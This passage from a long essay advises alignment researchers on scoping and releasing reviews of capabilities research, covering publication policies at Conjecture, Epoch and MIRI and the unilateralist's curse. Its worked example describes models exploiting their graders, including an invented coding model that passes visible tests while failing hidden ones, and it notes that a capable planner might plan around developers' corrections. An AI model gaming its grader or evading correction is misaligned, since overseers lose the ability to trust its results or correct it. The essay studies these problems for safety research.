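This plan is hard to time, because researchers have to stop publishing before the first dangerous result and may not foresee it. A reviewer has an easier task, because the results already exist and the reviewer can judge each one before deciding whether to include it.

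Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also replied, thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish. If publishing a project would do harm, its author could probably have found a better project. He thought it reasonable to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models, but that tracing more indirect effects was too difficult and paralysing to be worthwhile. A reviewer can apply this advice by choosing different papers to review.

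### What secrecy costs

When researchers keep their notes private, other people have to repeat the work. Suppose 20 alignment teams need to understand the same 50 papers, and a careful review of them takes four weeks to write. If each team writes its own, they spend 80 weeks in total. If one team publishes its review and each of the other 19 spends two working days reading it, the total is about 12 weeks. AI systems have reduced this saving for plain summaries, but much less for an experienced reviewer's judgement, which is also what capabilities researchers would most like to have.

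Private work also contains more mistakes. Authors take more care when they expect others to read their work, and readers catch some of the errors they miss. A public note can be wrong, as the one on differential privacy was, but anyone who knows the subject can correct it. One of Leake's critics argued that alignment researchers need this kind of criticism more than capabilities researchers do. Researchers can test a new training method by running it and seeing whether the model improves, but they often have no such test for a theory of how a model might deceive its developers, so they have to rely on other people's objections. Leake suspects that alignment researchers need less from outside, but the critic's view seems more plausible, at least for work that nobody can check by experiment.

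Secrecy can make researchers worse at judging what to keep secret. The same critic observed that people who are too frightened to test their ideas may continue to overrate them. Researchers who overrate their ideas will tend to overestimate the danger of publishing them.

Newcomers lose the most when research stays private. Private documents circulate among people who already know and trust each other, and Hobbhahn and Chan note that this group usually excludes anyone new to the field. Publishing is also the most obvious way for unknown researchers to get noticed by potential employers. A small field would find it hard to grow if newcomers could neither read its research nor get noticed for their own.

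Leake accepted that secrecy would make alignment research harder, but thought the present situation was worse. Leake acknowledged that no system existed for sharing such work privately, and advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. A commenter doubted that a good system could ever exist, because a community large enough to solve the problem would also attract spies and leak. That may be too pessimistic, since companies with thousands of employees do keep some secrets. But those companies have contracts and security staff, which a loose network of alignment researchers does not.

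## How can a review be limited to what alignment needs?

A reviewer who worries about both secrecy and openness can publish a smaller review, leaving out material that would help capabilities researchers and that alignment researchers can do without. The difficulty is telling which material that is. Someone who has just read fifty papers will find most of it interesting and will want to pass it on, so it helps to make the main decisions before reading. The reviewer could proceed like this:

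1. Write down the alignment question that the review should answer.
2. Fix a scope rule, which sets out the papers and details the review may include.
3. Include a paper only if it could change the answer.
4. Take from each paper only the details that the question needs, and use the same short form for every paper.
5. Leave out rankings by performance gain, recipes for training, and suggestions for combinations that nobody has tried.
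6. Ask someone else to read the draft as a capabilities team would, and to report what such a team would take from it.

The first four steps adapt a practice from medicine. Before starting a systematic review of clinical trials, researchers usually write a protocol that fixes their question, the studies they will accept and the data they will extract, mainly to stop themselves from favouring studies that suit a conclusion they already hold. The fifth step is an inference from the five routes by which a review could speed up capabilities research, and the sixth resembles a question on the X-Risk Sheet, a published checklist for safety papers. The combination of these six steps is a proposal and has no track record.

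### What each step is for

The review question has to be narrow enough to exclude some results. "What should alignment researchers know about reinforcement learning?" is too broad, because any result might be worth knowing. "When do models exploit the systems that grade them?" would exclude most of the literature, since most papers on reinforcement learning report only how well a method performed.

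Fixing the scope rule in advance keeps a review's omissions from revealing which papers matter for capabilities. When the user "the gears to ascension" withheld links, anyone who identified them would also have learned which papers that user thought important for capabilities. If a reviewer instead leaves out every paper that didn't measure exploitation, readers can't infer from an omission how powerful the paper's method is.

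A reviewer can easily misapply the third step by including only papers whose results changed the answer. The review would then omit studies that looked for a problem and didn't find it, making the problem seem more common than it is. The reviewer should therefore judge a paper by what it tested. One way to do this is to write down a provisional answer at the start, along with the kinds of evidence that would count against it, and then include any paper that looked for such evidence.

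The form helps mainly by keeping out the reviewer's offhand remarks, since it has no field for general impressions. A remark such as "surprisingly strong result, and it held up when I tried it" takes a few seconds to write and could be the most useful sentence in the review for a capabilities team.

In the fifth step, leaving out rankings removes most of what a review contributes through selection and verification. Leaving out recipes and untried combinations deals with translation and combination. Endorsement is harder to remove, because readers can still see who wrote the review. A narrow question helps a little, since including a paper then shows that it is relevant to the question, not that the reviewer admires it.

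Authors can't easily do the sixth step alone, because by the end of a draft they no longer notice much of what is in it. The outside reader should have experience training models and give specific answers, such as "I would try the second method on our own data". The author can then check whether the answer to the alignment question still holds without that detail. Whether the outside reader should also be able to block publication is a separate decision.

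The procedure makes a review harder to check. Medical reviewers normally list the studies they considered closely and rejected, with reasons, so that others can dispute their choices. A reviewer of capabilities papers who did the same could publish the reading list that the scope rule was meant to avoid. The reviewer can publish the number of papers rejected for each reason and show the full list to a colleague, but most readers will have to trust that the choices were fair.

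### Safety relative to capabilities

The best-developed published advice is for people who run experiments. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) considers how safety research can backfire. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) When a researcher raises a model's score on a safety test, the change may have affected only the behaviour the test measures, or it may have raised the score by making the model more capable in general. In the second case, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage.

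Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing whether a method improves general capabilities as well as the safety goal. Researchers can test general capabilities by measuring, for example, the model's accuracy at classifying ordinary images or its score in video games. The aim is to improve safety relative to general capabilities, though more cautious researchers can aim for no gain in capabilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice when an input is unlike anything it has seen. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher could improve anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. That would add no safety beyond what ordinary progress was going to bring. But some methods improve anomaly detection with hardly any change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count those as a clear contribution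 to safety.

They also offer researchers the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire about a safety paper. Its section on capabilities requires authors to explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and to name a way it could speed up the development of more capable or more dangerous systems. The second request is close to the sixth step of the procedure, but the authors are assessing their own work, which they have reason to view favorably.

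A reviewer has no model to measure but could count findings instead. Suppose a draft contains 60 findings and an outside reader marks 12 as useful to a capabilities team. The reviewer can then check how many of those 12 the review needs to answer its question. If it needs only three, the reviewer can cut the other nine. The count treats all findings as equal, though one of the remaining three could be more useful to a capabilities team than the nine that were cut. But the reviewer would at least have to defend particular sentences instead of the review as a whole.

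### How the wording of the question helps

In a forum post for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author considered how several areas of safety research might each advance capabilities. Their discussion of honesty is the most useful for reviewers. A truthful model must be accurate, calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) and honest (it states only what it believes). Making a model more accurate is ordinary capabilities research, so they chose honesty as the goal instead of truthfulness.

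A review can leave out larger training sets, better search and other ways of reducing errors if it asks how people can tell when a model is stating something it represents as false, rather than how to make models truthful. This narrower question still carries some risk. Hendrycks and a co-author point out that lie detection might uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which someone could use to draw out more advanced abilities. They suggest studying how a model represents truth instead of searching for the knowledge it contains.

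The post treats moral decision-making similarly. Some ethical theories judge an action by its consequences, so a model that applies them has to predict those consequences. The post advises researchers to rely on models' existing predictive ability rather than build better predictors to improve their ethics. A reviewer would likewise take the current level of capability as given and review only what happens at that level.

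The word "safety" in a paper's title doesn't settle whether the paper belongs in a review. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on general tests, then checked how closely the models' results on various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. A reviewer who collected the methods that do best on those safety tests could end up with a guide to making models more capable.

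Safety and capability may still be separable despite the correlation. Results on a safety test may follow capability across existing models only because nobody has yet tried to improve one without the other. Anomaly detection also tends to improve with accuracy, yet researchers have found methods that improve it without improving accuracy. A reviewer who sees a high correlation therefore has reason to look more closely at how a particular method works before including it.

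### An example: when do models exploit their graders?

In reinforcement learning, the grader is the person, program or other model that scores the model's behaviour. A model exploits its grader when it gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

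Steven Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, argues that this problem comes with the method. Developers want systems that find solutions the developers wouldn't have thought of, and he sees no principled difference between a clever solution and a loophole in the task specification. For example, a coding assistant asked to make sure that a file has no memory leaks could delete all the code, which the user doesn't want. Byrnes says that today's assistants mostly understand this but might sometimes do it anyway. His argument is conceptual and he doesn't estimate how often this happens, so a review could try to find out.

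Reviewers could ask under what conditions models exploit their graders, how people can tell, and how often it happens. The scope rule would include any paper that looked for exploitation, even if it found none, and exclude papers that reported only how well a method performed.

In an invented example, one of the admitted papers describes a coding model that a team trained in three ways. The grader runs tests that the model can see, and counts a problem as solved if the model's program passes them. Out of 100 problems, the three versions appear to solve 40, 48 and 61. The team then runs tests that the model has never seen and reads the programs that fail, to rule out ordinary bugs. The true figures are 38, 45 and 49, so the three versions exploited the grader on 2, 3 and 12 problems.

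The reviewer has to record the denominators of those numbers. The third version exploited the grader in 12% of its attempts but in 20% of its apparent successes (12 out of 61). Readers need the second figure to judge how far to trust a passing grade. If another paper reports only the first, the two papers' results will look more different than they are.

The third version was also the best at the task. A capabilities team would want to know its training method, which an alignment researcher mostly doesn't need.

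| Detail in the paper | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model could see the tests that the grader would run | Keep (a condition) |
| Programs passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones | Keep (a sign) |
| Exploitation made up 5% to 20% of apparent successes | Keep (a frequency) |
| A check on simpler problems found no exploitation | Keep (evidence against) |
| The third version solved the most problems | Drop |
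| The settings and order of problems used in training | Drop |
| The reviewer's idea for combining this method with another paper's | Drop |

The hardest details to handle are those useful to both alignment and capabilities research. Suppose the team trained the third version for longer than the second and also used a new method to choose which problems it practised on. Longer training may have made exploitation more common, and an alignment researcher would want to know that. Without describing the new method, the reviewer can report that the version with the most exploitation had also trained for longest, and add that the team changed something else at the same time, so training time may not be the cause.

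The outside reader might still find wording that draws attention to capabilities. If the draft says that "the strongest version exploited its grader most often", an engineer will want to look up how the team trained it. The reviewer can instead write that the rate of exploitation ranged from 5% to 20% and was highest after the longest training. The engineer could still find the training method in the original paper, but nothing in the review would prompt them to look for it.

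Even the details in the top half of the table have some value for capabilities. Byrnes says that developers currently deal with exploitation by training a system and seeing what it does. If it isn't what they wanted, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He credits this loop with making much of today's reinforcement learning research possible. A good list of signs of exploitation would help developers spot it sooner and so build better products.

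Byrnes also expects the loop to fail eventually, because a system that is good enough at planning will plan around its developers' corrections as it would any other obstacle. If he is right, a review that only helps people run the loop faster will do little for the problem he cares about most. A review of conditions and signs still seems worth publishing, because people who rely on these systems need to know when a high score is meaningless. The same reason would not easily justify publishing a list of remedies ranked by how much performance they recover.

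### A published review of capability gains

A published review shows how much detail a policy question needs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, surveys techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it better. The practical concern was governance, because if people can make a finished model much more capable at little cost, regulators can't judge it only by how its developer first trained it.

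Techniques like these improve different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues compared them by converting the improvements into compute-equivalent gains, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues later used for training methods. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique needed further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

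Those few figures are nearly enough for the policy question. Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer trains one with 3 × 10^25. A technique with a fivefold gain would make it perform, on the tasks that benefit, like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A regulator can conclude from this, without knowing which technique is best, that the rule needs a safety margin or that someone should retest models after they change.

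Davidson and colleagues also estimated gains for individual techniques, which are much more useful to a developer. A common measure lets a policymaker see how large the gains are, but it also lets an engineer compare techniques that nobody had put on the same scale. They could have published a range for each broad type of technique and shown the separate estimates only to people who wanted to check them.

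However, there was a good reason to publish the details: sceptical readers could hardly have assessed a range without them. The estimates relied heavily on judgement because they came from other people's published results rather than new experiments. The details also probably did little to speed up capabilities research, since the best-known techniques in the survey were already popular.

### Choosing a safer question

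Sometimes the most effective way to limit a review is to study something else. Byrnes works on the safety of a possible future AI that learns and thinks roughly as the brain does, and he chooses which parts of the brain to study partly based on what the knowledge would make possible.

An earlier post in his series, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. In his account, its outputs are useless at the start of life and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and sends signals to the Learning Subsystem that work like rewards in reinforcement learning. A squirrel and a person might have similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status.

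In *Conclusion*, the final post in the series (published in 2022, revised in January 2026), Byrnes rates research programmes by how much he would like people to work on them. He gives five stars out of five to finding out how the Steering Subsystem produces human social instincts. He gives "negative 5 stars" to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms, because he wants people to learn much more about whether and how they could use a brain-like AI safely before anyone can build one. He takes a star off even a programme to check his own claims about neuroscience, partly because some of that work would come uncomfortably close to the learning algorithms.

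His choice depends on people being able to study rewards and learning separately, and he gives a reason to think they can. Researchers who want to know how rats learn from rewards need only one thing rats like and one they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. They don't have to know everything a rat's brain treats as rewarding. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none directly on what it finds rewarding, which he considers the more important question for safety.

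The boundary between the two subsystems is a useful but imperfect rule for limiting a review. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would probably need an innate curiosity drive early in training to work at all, and that drive belongs to the Steering Subsystem. A review that included curiosity would therefore be partly about how to build a capable system. He doesn't think social instincts raise the same problem, since some high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack the usual ones and still understand the world well. A reviewer who followed his reasoning would include sympathy and guilt but leave out curiosity, although all three belong to the Steering Subsystem.

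### Does a narrow scope leak less?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether this kind of narrowing works. The forum commenter who wanted interpretability researchers to study models' values argued that people who explore without an aim find whatever is easiest, and that little of it helps alignment. The commenter expected targeted research to do better.

Another participant replied that targeted research can solve only the problems it targets. Exploration is more likely to help with problems that nobody knew about, and in alignment those may be the most dangerous. This participant also questioned the idea that a discovery must help capabilities more because capabilities are easier to advance. A new way to make a model more capable may add nothing if many already exist, whereas a method that works for alignment would be extremely valuable if there are hardly any.

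A more basic objection is that the two kinds of knowledge can't be separated. One alignment researcher wrote that "it's all one tech tree", meaning that later discoveries about neural networks all build on the same earlier ones. The researcher compared this with quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for building reactors and building bombs. On this view, better understanding helps alignment and capabilities about equally, as Hobbhahn and Chan also suspected of interpretability. Some insights may help one more than the other, but people will often find out which only years after publication.

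This objection is strongest against deep explanations. A full explanation of why models exploit their graders would probably help people build better graders, which developers could use to train more capable models. No scope rule could prevent that, because the explanation itself would be what helped them. The reviewer would have to decide whether the explanation was worth publishing despite its use in advancing capabilities.

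Most of the material in a capabilities review is not fundamental. For example, the order in which a team presented its training problems and the four-point margin by which one method beat another are specific details of later work. A reviewer can cut such details without a theory of how alignment and capabilities relate.

The answers to some questions can help capabilities work however carefully the reviewer scopes the questions. Another commenter worried about research into when language models show situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what they are and what circumstances they are in. Someone could use the findings to give models more of it. As with the question about graders, the answer would be a list of conditions. Developers don't want models that exploit their graders, so they will use that list to avoid the conditions. But they may well want models that understand their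 own situation, and then the list comes close to being instructions for producing them. A reviewer therefore has to draw up a new table of what to keep and what to drop for each question.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a different reason not to apply the third step too strictly: accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause. They criticise the demand that all safety research lead directly to preventing a specific failure. That demand would exclude research on indirect causes, such as poor monitoring or an organisation's attitude to safety. A reviewer who accepted only papers that measured exploitation could miss one showing that engineers routinely ignore warnings from their monitoring tools, which might explain why exploitation goes unnoticed.

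A reviewer can avoid some of these problems by reading widely and publishing narrowly. They can read anything that looks relevant, since private reading spreads nothing. If they find an unexpected problem, they can start a second review with its own question and scope rule instead of stretching the first. The commenter who favoured targeted research suggested a similar approach to experiments, in which researchers explore freely but report only what bears on the problem.

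When a reviewer leaves out details, other people lose the chance to notice what the reviewer missed. In the invented paper, the new way of choosing practice problems might have been the real cause of the exploitation. A reader with the right experience might have recognised this at once, but the reviewer had left the method out as a detail about performance.

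## Who decides on release, and which safeguards work?

An outside reader who reviews a draft from a capabilities team's perspective may object to a passage that the author wants to keep, and someone then has to decide whether it stays. Most reviewers work alone and decide for themselves. A few organisations have written down who decides and how, and two of them, Conjecture and Epoch, settled on very different arrangements.

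### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture classifies its work as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project within a looser group, such as the whole company, or the company and one other alignment organisation. Public information is open to anyone and includes anything posted on a forum.

Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may mention more widely. An "infohazard coordinator" has access to every project. When the company published the policy in July 2022, its chief executive held this role, and three colleagues were next in line to replace him.

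Conjecture's policy makes it easier to make a project secret than to make it public. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start out secret. All the project's members and the coordinator have to agree before it moves from secret to private. Before a private project becomes public, all the members have to agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders has to approve. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy, and Christiano was one of the people it was considering.

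Staff share secret and private information in conversation where they can, since written messages leave copies. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers. It is more lenient about mistakes because it wants people to report them quickly.

The policy covers even the company's interest in published techniques, so an employee who wanted to post an annotated list of ways to train networks faster would probably need the outsiders' approval.

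Some readers worried that the procedure would be slow. One commenter expected that consulting outsiders would take months rather than the days people had planned for, and suggested getting the outsiders to promise an answer within a month. They also wanted the coordinator to answer simple questions about sharing on the same day. They thought a second person should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who is the only one to know everything has nobody to discuss strategy with.

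Another reader complained that the policy describes a process but hardly helps anyone decide whether a particular idea is hazardous, and why. Apart from five examples, it leaves that judgement to project leads and the coordinator. The complaint is mostly fair, though one of the worked cases that Conjecture added for its staff does touch on the question. It lets an employee freely discuss an idea that helps alignment and has only a low chance of improving capabilities. But the policy doesn't define "low", and sensible employees could easily disagree.

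Senior specialists in preventing engineered pandemics also set different thresholds for what is too dangerous to discuss. Newcomers struggle to learn these thresholds because explaining why something is dangerous can itself reveal dangerous information. One writer in that field proposed a manual that errs on the side of caution, along with a trusted person whom newcomers could text to ask whether something is hazardous. Reviewers of machine learning papers have an easier task because they can settle most cases with a scope rule, without judging how dangerous a paper is.

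Conjecture's policy was still on its website in August 2026, which doesn't establish that staff still follow it.

### Epoch's policy

Epoch is a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning. Much of its work is collecting and analysing what others have published, so it resembles an ordinary reviewer more than a company that trains its own models does. A staff member described its policy when someone asked how Epoch avoided getting people excited about building larger models.

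Authors at Epoch announced plans to publish a paper or post, and any staff member could object. The staff then discussed the objection and held the text back if they concluded that the harm would outweigh the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately, deciding case by case who should see it.

The staff member recalled three in-depth discussions about particular work, none of which led to a substantive change. But they also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. They thought staff were good at anticipating problems and choosing a less conspicuous framing before anyone had to object.

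These numbers come from one person's memory, and nobody outside Epoch can tell whether the dropped projects would have done any harm. Still, they suggest that formal objections mattered less than knowing a colleague might object. That knowledge probably changed what people wrote, so there was little left to change by the time a finished text was discussed. If so, a reviewer will benefit more from showing someone the plan for a review than from showing them only the finished draft.

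Another participant downvoted the question about the record, partly because an organisation with secret projects might have to lie in reply, but later retracted the downvote. Conjecture deals with this problem by telling staff to admit, if asked directly, that they have a policy of withholding some things. A lone reviewer could do the same, perhaps with a sentence prepared in advance. One commenter on Conjecture's policy recommended preparing such statements because people who have to improvise may reveal more than they intend.

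Epoch's arrangement takes much less effort than Conjecture's, and it suits work in which most texts are harmless. It isn't clear whether Epoch still uses it.

### MIRI's default of nondisclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further than either. Under the policy Nate Soares announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes nondisclosure by default as covering its research overall.

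MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means for an AI system to have an aim, and thought it very hard to predict where such insights would lead. Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so its inventors could publish it without speeding anyone up. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that classify pictures, though it doesn't classify pictures itself. A new insight about alignment might turn out to be like either one, and MIRI might not know which for years.

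He also reported that the policy helped the researchers themselves, by letting them explore an idea before worrying about publication. Researchers who expected to publish had been shying away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for possible effects on capabilities. They said they could think more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside.

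MIRI expected this to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money, get feedback and collaborate with people elsewhere. It called these drawbacks substantial and thought it would face most of them in full.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the step seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Those data are hard to interpret. MIRI describes the research directions behind the 2018 announcement as its main focus from 2017 to 2020. After several years of considering other options, it made policy and communications its top focus. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy sped up the research, as MIRI had hoped, or slowed it down by keeping critics away. It is also unclear whether the default still applies, though it would now cover a much smaller part of MIRI's work.

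MIRI's main argument is weaker for reviews, because the uses of a published training method are easier to foresee than those of a new idea about the nature of goals, and the method is already public. But the point about thinking freely applies equally to reviews. A reviewer can write uncensored private notes and decide afterwards what to release, as long as the notes and the review are separate files.

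### Advice for everyone else

Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations interested in AI, published a white paper with six recommendations on releasing new research, addressed to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The group's accompanying guidance starts from the view that open publication is usually the responsible choice, and that authors have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

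In two useful questions from its list for authors, an author imagines regretting the publication a year later and asks why, then does the same for the decision not to publish. Someone worried about information hazards will find the first question easier to answer, but a reviewer who can't think of an answer to the second probably has no strong reason to publish.

The guidance also suggests a pool of experts who would advise on difficult cases under nondisclosure agreements, which would help reviewers who have no colleagues to ask. It warns that researchers may avoid internal review altogether if it is cumbersome, and recommends a quick way to identify low-risk work so that only the rest needs close review. It also notes that a company might use responsible publication as a cover for protecting its intellectual property, and that outsiders could not tell the difference.

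Computer security researchers have a well-established custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Partnership on AI notes that AI researchers often have nobody equivalent to notify. With capabilities reviews, the custom would be counterproductive, because the organisations best placed to act on an early warning are the ones the reviewer is worried about helping.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues give developers of advanced AI more demanding advice in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They recommend a review board drawn from a company's safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each decision to publish, and private, time-stamped repositories for findings the company withholds. They also point out that a company can later release what it withholds but can't take back what it has released, so under deep uncertainty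 there is some reason to wait.

Delaying a review has effects that can't be undone, because alignment researchers lose time they could have spent using it. MIRI conceded that the later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it. Publication is still harder to reverse than delay, but this difference matters most when a text could do serious and lasting damage, and few reviews of published papers could.

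### How quickly secrets leak

Conjecture defends its access lists by calculating how likely 30 people are to keep a secret. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it, and one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all 30 keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The table gives Conjecture's three figures for 30 people and applies the same formula to smaller groups.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
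|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

The percentages in the left-hand column are illustrative and don't specify a time period. Conjecture notes elsewhere in the policy that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year, a group of 30 has about a 1% chance of keeping it for three years, and a group of five has a 46% chance. A small group has a reasonable chance of keeping a secret for a few months.

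For a review of public papers, the calculation overstates the risk in one respect. It counts any lapse as a total failure, but a member who mentions one paper over lunch reveals only one entry. The more serious risk is that someone forwards the file, which is unusually easy to do with a review because its author has tried to make it short, clear and complete.

### When any one person can publish

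A group can release too much even if nobody leaks and everybody means well. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take an action alone and want to take it only if it would do good. Each member estimates the action's value, sometimes wrongly. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it would do good. The most optimistic member therefore makes the decision, and the larger the group, the more that member is likely to overestimate the action's value.

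Suppose ten alignment researchers have all noticed the same obscure capabilities paper, and it would be better if none of them publicised it. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that a post about it is safe. If p is the chance that one person makes the mistake and N is the number of people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A post about the paper appears 40% of the time, even though each researcher is right 95% of the time. With 20 researchers, this rises to 64%.

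The calculation assumes that the researchers make their mistakes independently, but people who read the same forums and know each other tend to make the same mistakes. If the ten always agreed, the chance would be 5%, so the chance for such a group is between 5% and 40%.

One of the historical examples resembles a hazardous review. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake, but the four governments' restraint did not keep the mechanism secret once a fifth party disagreed.

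People can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. A reviewer can ask why nobody else has recommended a paper that looks so powerful. Others may not have noticed it, or several may have noticed it and decided to keep quiet, which would be evidence against posting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much to correct in a simple model where the true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate both typically vary by about one unit. Someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four people, above 1. So a reviewer who thinks three others could have written the same post should publish it only if the estimated benefits exceed the estimated harm by at least about the typical error in such estimates.

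*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the common belief that the unilateralist's curse afflicts any group of agents, whatever they know about their situation. People who know about the curse can allow for it, although they need some idea of how many other agents there are.

If the people concerned can talk to each other, they can vote on release. If each of ten people independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, the chance that six or more are wrong together is about three in a million. That figure is unrealistic because people who discuss a draft share assumptions, and a vote protects them much less when they are wrong for the same reason. An outside reader from a different background may help more than several extra colleagues.

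A rule that everyone must agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose a review would do good, and each of ten people has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any of them can block it, it will be blocked 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of veto as the same curse in reverse. Conjecture's rule that all members of a project must agree to its release has this weakness. At the same 5% error rate, the chance of a mistaken veto rises from 14% with three members to 46% with twelve. A commenter pointed out that the policy made the most widely known secrets the hardest to declassify, and proposed a rule less sensitive to group size. At Epoch an objection only started a discussion, so a mistaken one took up some time but didn't necessarily stop anything.

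Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a more general objection to this deference, which is that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of the others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue for the conclusion in its title. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias in its favour was a useful correction.

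By the same reasoning, whether alignment researchers should defer more depends on which way they already lean. The Epoch staff member thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters, while Leake thought many publish by default. They may both be right about different people. For a reviewer who already tends towards silence, another rule favouring silence would make things worse.

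### Forms of release

Whoever decides on release has options between full publication and withholding. Partnership on AI sorts these options by when a text comes out, who may see it, which parts are included and what readers may do with it. Six forms of release seem practical for a review of capabilities papers.

| Form | What it blocks | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text | Use of the details that the author cut | Readers can't notice what the author missed in them | Visible gaps show what matters, and old versions survive |
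| Findings without the paper list | Selection of papers | Readers can't check the findings or credit their authors | A reader traces a distinctive finding to its source |
| Private circulation | Access by most capabilities researchers | Newcomers and outside critics never see it | Somebody forwards it |
| Delay | Early use | Alignment researchers wait too | The text is still useful when it comes out |
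| Access on request | Casual readers and most automated collection | The author has to vet people | Applicants mislead the author or pass on copies |
| Markers or access limits against automated collection | Collection by software that respects them | Search tools may also miss the text | Other software ignores them, or somebody reposts the text |

Nobody seems to have tested editing, private circulation and access on request against each other. The last two depend on every reader's discretion, but nobody can forward a detail that the author left out. Authors should therefore cut hazardous details before restricting who can read the rest.

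Cuts to a review shouldn't be visible, because a black bar or a note such as "one further method omitted" shows a reader where to look, especially if the review cites the paper that the method came from. It is safer to rewrite the passage so that it makes sense without the missing detail. The author also has to destroy or protect earlier drafts. Conjecture warns its staff that Google Docs keeps a document's editing history, so anyone who can open it may still find a deleted passage. It advises them to share view-only copies with named people instead of a link that anyone can use.

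Even careful editing depends on the author's judgement about which parts are safe. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical organisation that withholds part of its research after a thorough risk analysis but misjudges the risk of publishing the rest. A student then reconstructs the whole system from the published parts. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by describing a problem so exactly that the description reveals the method that caused it.

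Leaving the sources out of a list of findings conceals them less well than it used to, because an AI system that searches by meaning could probably find a paper in seconds from a sentence such as "exploitation rose from 5% to 20% of apparent successes after longer training". Rounding the figures or combining several studies into a range makes the search harder. But honest readers lose a lot when sources are missing, because they can't tell a careful review from an invented one. After the false citations that language models used to produce, they have good reason to ask which one they are reading. The review's author can reduce this loss by giving the full list of sources to two or three independent people who are willing to state publicly that they checked it.

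Delaying a review helps only if something changes in the meantime. If capabilities researchers would have noticed a paper within six months anyway, a review published now speeds them up by as much as six months, while one published six months later hardly speeds them up at all. The delay also sets alignment researchers back six months, unless they would have found the paper sooner by themselves. For an obscure paper that nobody else would find, waiting postpones the harm without reducing it.

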